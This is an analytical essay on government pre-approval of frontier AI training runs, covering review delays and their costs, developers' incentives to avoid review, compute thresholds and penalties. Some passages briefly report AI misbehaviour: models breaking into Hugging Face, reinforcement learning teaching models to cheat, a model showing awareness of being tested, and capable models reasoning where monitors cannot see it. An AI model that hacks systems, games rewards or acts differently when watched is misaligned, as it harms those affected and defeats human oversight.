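A court order to decide avoids approving or refusing a run by accident, but it is slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that courts can compel an agency to act only where the law requires it to, so the statute would have to require a decision. Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials, observes that a second deadline is hardly enough of a remedy for an agency that has missed the first. If that second deadline were 90 days away, as it can be under NEPA, idle chips in the example cluster could cost another $510 million.

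If officials can't monitor a frontier training run once it starts, refusal with a fast appeal seems the safest default. If they can monitor and stop it, automatic approval may be reasonable for a run that resembles earlier ones, and automatic refusal for anything much larger.

### Paying for more reviewers

More staff would reduce the need to choose between a late decision and a careless one. The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, attributes about two thirds of the fall in approval times between 1991 and 2002 to the user fee program. Most of the effect came in the first five years.

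The program combined the fees with deadlines, so we can't tell from these figures how much the extra money would have achieved alone. The combination is also risky. Carpenter and colleagues note that the FDA could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees, and the staff they pay for, if it missed too many deadlines. In 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency planned to spend on reviewing new drugs.

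AI developers could easily afford to pay for reviewers. An agency could employ 50 specialists, at a full cost of $400,000 each, for $20 million a year, about what it costs to leave the example cluster idle for three and a half days. But a regulator with a handful of large applicants would depend heavily on each of them for funding. It would be safer to charge every developer above a compute threshold an annual fee that didn't vary with how fast the agency worked or what it decided. The NEPA fee that Congress introduced in 2025 buys the applicant a shorter deadline, so it could increase the pressure to rush as well as paying for staff.

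Harvard Magazine reports that Carpenter wants Congress to fund more FDA staff and to pay attention to the quality of reviews as well as their speed. This is sound advice even if the FDA's economists are right that the agency's deadlines did no measurable harm, because extra reviewers can shorten the wait without giving any reviewer less time to think.

### Stopping the clock

Officials also need a way to postpone a decision when evidence is missing. The FDA can extend its deadline by three months if a company submits major new data during a review. An AI regulator could pause the review clock while it waited for the developer to answer a specific question. The developer would then have a reason to reply quickly, and the agency wouldn't have to approve a run because a test result was late.

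Without limits, though, this power would make the deadline meaningless. An agency could ask a trivial question on day 89 of a 90-day review, or call every application incomplete. The law could allow one pause at each stage and require written reasons for it. The agency should also publish the total time from application to decision, including pauses, because rent on the chips is still due during a pause.

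Cohen and colleagues suggest that some drugs approved in busy periods get a second review before they go on sale. A full second review of a training run would be expensive if the cluster had to wait for it. But an AI regulator could let the run begin and have different staff check the decision during the run's first week, before most of the computing is done.

### Who would review a training run?

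A drug reviewer starts with far more evidence than an AI reviewer would have. According to Cohen and colleagues, human trials typically last five to ten years, and an application can run to more than 100,000 pages. About 90 percent of the drugs that enter human trials never win approval. Before a training run there is no model to test, so officials would have to judge a forecast, the developer's security, and its plan for stopping if something went wrong.

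The people best able to judge that forecast mostly work for the applicants. The US National Security Agency and Britain's AI Security Institute have some experience testing models. That experience would help officials assess an earlier model from the same developer, but they can't predict from a cyber test of that model what a run with five times the computation will produce.

The US government hasn't published the framework it uses under the June 2026 executive order. Outsiders don't know the pass marks, how many models officials have cleared, or who makes the final decision. The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that officials will sometimes impose expensive delays. But the public hears mainly about cases in which the government intervened, so we probably wouldn't know if officials had approved 20 other models after barely looking at the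 results.

Publishing the approval rate would help a little to show whether reviewers approve too easily, but a high rate wouldn't prove that they do. The FDA approves about 60 percent of new drug applications, after trials have eliminated most candidates. Developers might likewise drop their worst plans before applying. A better sign would be how often reviews changed something, such as the size of a run or the security around it.

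A regulator could test whether the cost of delay makes reviewers approve too easily by mixing invented applications with known flaws in with the real ones, much as undercover testers carry fake weapons through airport security. If reviewers caught the flaws in a quiet month but missed them when a developer was complaining that delay cost $5.6 million a day, the agency would know that the pressure was affecting their decisions. Counting later disasters would take too long. Economists still disagree about the effects of deadlines after studying 314 drugs, and a regulator that reviewed 20 frontier runs a year would need almost 16 years to review that many.

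## Does the cost of delay make developers avoid review?

A 30-day hold would give many developers a financial reason to avoid review, and the easiest ways to avoid it would probably be legal. No government appears to have required approval before a training run, so nobody has seen how AI developers would respond. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The evidence on avoidance therefore comes from other fields, including French labor law, environmental review and export controls on chips.

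### When concealing a run would pay

Suppose a developer could start a run without telling the government. It would save the cost of the hold, C, but it would risk a penalty F if officials found out. If q is the chance that they do, a developer that cares only about money conceals the run when

C > q × F

A penalty must therefore exceed C / q to deter developers from avoiding review. The table shows this threshold for a 30-day hold on the example cluster. The hold costs $170 million in idle chips, or $610 million including profit lost to the delay.

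| Chance of detection | Penalty needed, $170 million hold | Penalty needed, $610 million hold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $189 million | $678 million |
| 50% | $340 million | $1.2 billion |
| 10% | $1.7 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 1% | $17 billion | $61 billion |

When deciding whether to avoid review, a developer will count all the profit it loses from the delay, even though rivals gain much of that profit. Its incentive to avoid review can therefore be greater than the harm the delay does to everyone else.

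If a developer caught avoiding review still has to stop and wait, it has saved nothing, so the penalty can be smaller by the cost of one hold. At a 50 percent chance of detection, a $170 million penalty would then be enough to deter a developer from avoiding a hold that costs $170 million. The penalty must be larger if enforcement is slow, because at an interest rate of 10 percent, a fine paid five years later is worth only 62 percent as much today.

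Detection should be fairly likely for the largest runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 140 megawatts, so a developer could hardly hide it. Officials would find it harder to learn what the chips were computing, so q would depend on records, inspections and employees willing to report a violation.

The model also leaves out reasons a developer might accept regulation. In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state AI safety law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The existing law had not covered the break-in (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A company may want a rule that also binds its rivals or helps it win back public trust. But supporting SB 53 costs a company little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) explains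 that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. OpenAI might be less willing to support a law that kept its clusters waiting for government review.

### Legal ways to avoid a hold

A developer could legally avoid review by training a smaller model, using training methods that the rule doesn't cover, or training in another country. No penalty can deter this, and a developer will do it whenever the hold costs more than the alternative.

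For a smaller run, we can estimate where that point lies. Rivals' training computation grows about fivefold a year and their algorithms improve about 3.5-fold, so together these raise the effective size of their runs 17.5-fold a year. A developer that waits T days falls behind by a factor of

g = 17.5^(T/365)

For a 30-day hold, g is about 1.27, so a developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would fall less far behind by cutting it to a threshold of 10^26 FLOP than by waiting for approval. If the developer can improve its own algorithms while it waits, it falls behind only by the growth in rivals' computation, and cutting makes sense for fewer runs.

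| Length of hold | Largest run worth cutting to 10^26 FLOP, fixed plan | Same, if the plan improves during the hold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 90 days | 2.0 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 180 days | 4.1 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| One year | 17.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |

A short hold would make shrinking a run to avoid review worthwhile only if the run were just above the threshold. A one-year hold could make it worthwhile even for a run as large as Grok 4's, the largest known. These estimates leave out the rent on idle chips and the computing that a smaller run saves, both of which make shrinking more attractive.

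If a government wants developers to train smaller models, this kind of avoidance partly achieves its aim. But officials would learn nothing about a run just below the threshold, even though its risks might be almost the same as those of a run just above it.

Moving abroad is a slower response. Two 30-day holds a year would cost $340 million in idle chips, or 8.5 percent of the example cluster's $4 billion price. That is unlikely to make a developer abandon a working data center, especially one under a multi-year lease, but it could influence where the developer builds the next one. A government can reduce the incentive to move by applying its rule to anyone who sells models in the country, wherever they train them, as the European Union's AI Act does. The government would then have to inspect clusters abroad or trust another government to do it.

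### French companies with 49 employees

Many companies will stay smaller to avoid a rule, as the response to French labor law shows. A French company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee and send the labor ministry detailed information on its staff, among other requirements. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at exactly 50. The United States had no such bulge.

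They estimated that the rules cost firms above the line as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. A well-run company that would otherwise have had 52 employees might stay at 49 to avoid this cost, while one that would have had 500 pays it and hires slightly fewer people. In one of their numerical examples, no firm has between 50 and 59 employees. In the real data, the number of firms dips above the line but doesn't fall to zero. They attribute this partly to errors in the data and the time firms take to adjust.

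Garicano and colleagues estimate the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if French wages could fall freely. Small firms gained, workers lost, and large firms lost to a lesser extent. These estimates depend on their model of the economy, but the clustering is visible in a simple count of firms.

A regulator could look for the same pattern in training runs if developers also reported runs below the threshold. But it would have much less data. The French study covered a whole country's firms, while there may be only about 20 frontier runs a year, so a few runs at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP could easily be a coincidence.

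### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached both a set level of computing performance and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds. By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800.

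These chips were legal and still very useful for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 the US government dropped the limit on connection speed and restricted both chips based on their computing performance. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less computing performance but fast memory, making it well suited to running finished models.

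Officials eventually made redesigning chips riskier. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limit and enable AI work in China, she would restrict the new chip "the very next day". In April 2025 the government began requiring licenses for the H20 as well, which Nvidia said could cost it up to $5.5 billion. But the first correction had taken a year, during which Nvidia sold the chips that the original rule was supposed to stop. By the estimate used above, AI developers' algorithms improve 3.5-fold in a year, so a compute threshold could become outdated before officials finished revising it.

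### Environmental reviews of half a project

A large project can look harmless if an agency reviews it in pieces. Under NEPA, each piece might need only a short environmental assessment, while the whole project would need a full environmental impact statement. Lawyers call this segmentation, and courts have often ruled against it.

In 1985 a federal appeals court ruled that the Forest Service could not assess a logging road in Idaho separately from the timber sales that would use it. The road made economic sense only as a way to reach the timber, which could not be hauled out without it. In 2014 another appeals court ruled that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission should have considered a gas pipeline upgrade together with three others on the same pipeline, but the disputed upgrade was already in service by then.

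Courts generally ask whether each piece of a project would be worth building on its own. Officials could ask something similar about two training runs, but the answer would seldom be clear. Developers routinely use one model to generate data for the next or to help with research for it, so a strict test could connect nearly all of a company's runs.

Barring developers from splitting a project into parts doesn't always bring the project under review. In the early 1970s, Texas wanted to build both ends of an expressway in San Antonio before dealing with the middle, which would cross a park. A federal appeals court stopped the work until officials had reviewed the whole road. In 1973, Congress let Texas withdraw the expressway from the federal highway program, and the state finished it without federal money or a NEPA review.

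The rules on segmentation may also be getting weaker. In 2025 the White House removed the regulations that defined connected projects, and the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies about how much a review should cover.

### Why compute thresholds fit current training poorly

A review that applied only above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in both California's and New York's frontier AI laws, would already exempt many leading models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less compute than that, including some that set performance records. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

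"Most" allows for exceptions, and in the same discussion a commenter called Vladimir_Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, may have used more. The result is still surprising, because in early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025).

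Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved very quickly. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, says Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. The developer would still need a great deal of computing for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, a compute threshold has to fall just as fast to keep covering the same level of capability. A threshold of 10^26 FLOPs would need to drop to about 2.9 × 10^25 after one year and 8 × 10^24 after two. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would impose costs on smaller developers and could give richer ones an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed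 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

Sacks also said the proposed line is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. The 10^27 figure seems too high, since the largest known run used half that much and most of this year's Claude models used less than a tenth. But the worry about smaller developers is reasonable. At the earlier H100 price, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16.5 million. It would take 29 days on 10,000 chips, so leaving them idle for a 30-day hold would roughly double the cost.

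### Limits on pretraining alone

One alternative is to measure the model instead of the computation. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each lab adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. Labs would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behavior. The commitment would be voluntary, but a government could use the same measure to decide which runs need approval.

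Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning. The table shows how much that can matter, using OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's own capability index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
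|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Another drawback is that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. Making the finished model look weaker costs more, because the developer has to either sell a worse product or lie about it.

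Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one gives rewards can teach a model to cheat. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, its models' scores ranged from 2.67 for the large Fable 5.2 to 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5, with lower scores being better. Kaplan treats this evidence as preliminary because Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of knowing it was being tested.

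However, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but thinks monitoring models can improve as well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's concerns, that labs could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train.

The same problem applies to a review that delays only pretraining. Reinforcement learning on an existing model is one of the most convenient uses for a waiting cluster, so a developer could earn back most of the cost of its chips by doing training that officials weren't reviewing. Anthropic's own delay also has this gap.

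*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely rest on the assumption that developers make AI more capable by pretraining larger models. If developers improve models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer when someone uses them, a rule based on the size of the pretraining run covers less of what makes models capable.

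Caputo's evidence included signs that pretraining was reaching its limits, which now look less convincing. The evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. But if developers achieve such gains mainly through better algorithms, the size of a run is still a less useful guide for officials than it used to be, which supports Caputo's conclusion even though the argument about pretraining limits has weakened.

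### Counting all of a project's compute

Officials could count everything a developer spends on making a model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend including the compute used for synthetic data, discarded versions and any larger model whose outputs help train the new one. DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on V3, but that figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that V3 learned from.

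Counting all of a project's computing, instead of only the final run's, can change which runs need approval. If a final run uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP and accounts for a quarter of the project's computing, the project total is 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The project would exceed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP even though the final run alone would not.

Casper and colleagues would also set a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can replace computing with expensive human-written data. They would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that the rule doesn't discourage it. They would also require itemized reports that an auditor could check.

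Some of the counting would remain arbitrary. As they acknowledge, basic research may contribute to several models, and no formula can determine exactly how much belongs to each. They also exempt open models that a developer gets free from someone else. That is sensible for a small company, but the best open-weight model is now only about three months behind the best public closed ones, so the exemption could cover most of the work behind a powerful new model. A pre-training review would also take place before the developer has done much of the computing, so officials would have to rely on the developer's forecast and check the total later.

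Full counting also can't solve the problem of better algorithms. If the Claude figures already include reinforcement learning, counting it will not bring those models above 10^26.

### Regulating the company

A government could instead apply its rule to every company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research. Splitting a run or changing the training method would then not exempt a company from the rule. Casper and colleagues mention regulating developers or families of similar models, but leave the details to others. California's law already does some of this by placing extra duties on frontier developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

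Company-level rules work better for continuous oversight than for approving individual runs. Outside evaluators working inside a company, an arrangement Anthropic and OpenAI have both accepted, can examine unreleased models regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Larsen and Dean's plan for logging every job would also make it harder to move work between categories. But if every run at a large company needed approval, officials would have to read thousands of applications for harmless experiments, and if only some runs needed it, officials would need another threshold to decide which ones.

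A company can also try to stay below a company-level threshold. The French rule applied to whole companies, and they still clustered at 49 employees. An AI developer might spread its work among several partners, each below the threshold. Casper and colleagues deal with this by treating formal partners as one developer, but informal cooperation would be harder to classify. A new company with a dangerous plan might also have too little revenue or past spending to be covered.

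### Penalties scaled to revenue

A fixed fine can be much too small to deter a developer. California's law, as passed in 2025, allows up to $1 million per violation. If the same maximum applied to a pre-training review, a developer facing a hold that would cost $170 million would save money by breaking the law, even if it were certain to be caught.

The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a model provider's worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. If Anthropic's revenue were $17 billion every quarter, its third-quarter pace, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A fine that large would deter Anthropic from avoiding a hold that costs $170 million if the chance of detection were above 8 percent. If the hold cost the full $610 million, the chance would have to be above 30 percent.

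Revenue is a poor basis for fining a young company that has billions of dollars from investors but few customers. Its largest possible fine might be €15 million, while its idle cluster costs as much as anyone else's. A government could base the fine on the developer's computing budget, or ban it from selling or using a model it trained without approval. In the earlier example, losing the new model would cost the developer $1.8 billion in extra profit.

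Very large penalties have their own drawbacks. Companies will spend years fighting them in court, and officials may hesitate to impose one for what could have been an honest mistake in counting FLOP. A developer that discovers its own violation also has more reason to keep quiet, unless the law reduces the penalty for those who report themselves.

### Making the hold shorter

A shorter hold gives developers less reason to avoid review legally or to conceal a run. If staged approval cut the hold to ten days, the delay would cost about $56 million in idle chips and $148 million in lost profit. At a 10 percent chance of detection, a penalty of about $2 billion would deter concealment, compared with $6.1 billion for a 30-day hold. Only runs within about 8 percent of the threshold would be worth shrinking to avoid the wait.

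A government might shorten the hold by giving officials less time to think, which risks making them approve too much. Patent examiners with less time to review applications granted more of them, and developers have little reason to avoid a review if officials approve almost everything. Starting the review earlier reduces this risk, but officials then have to judge a less definite plan.
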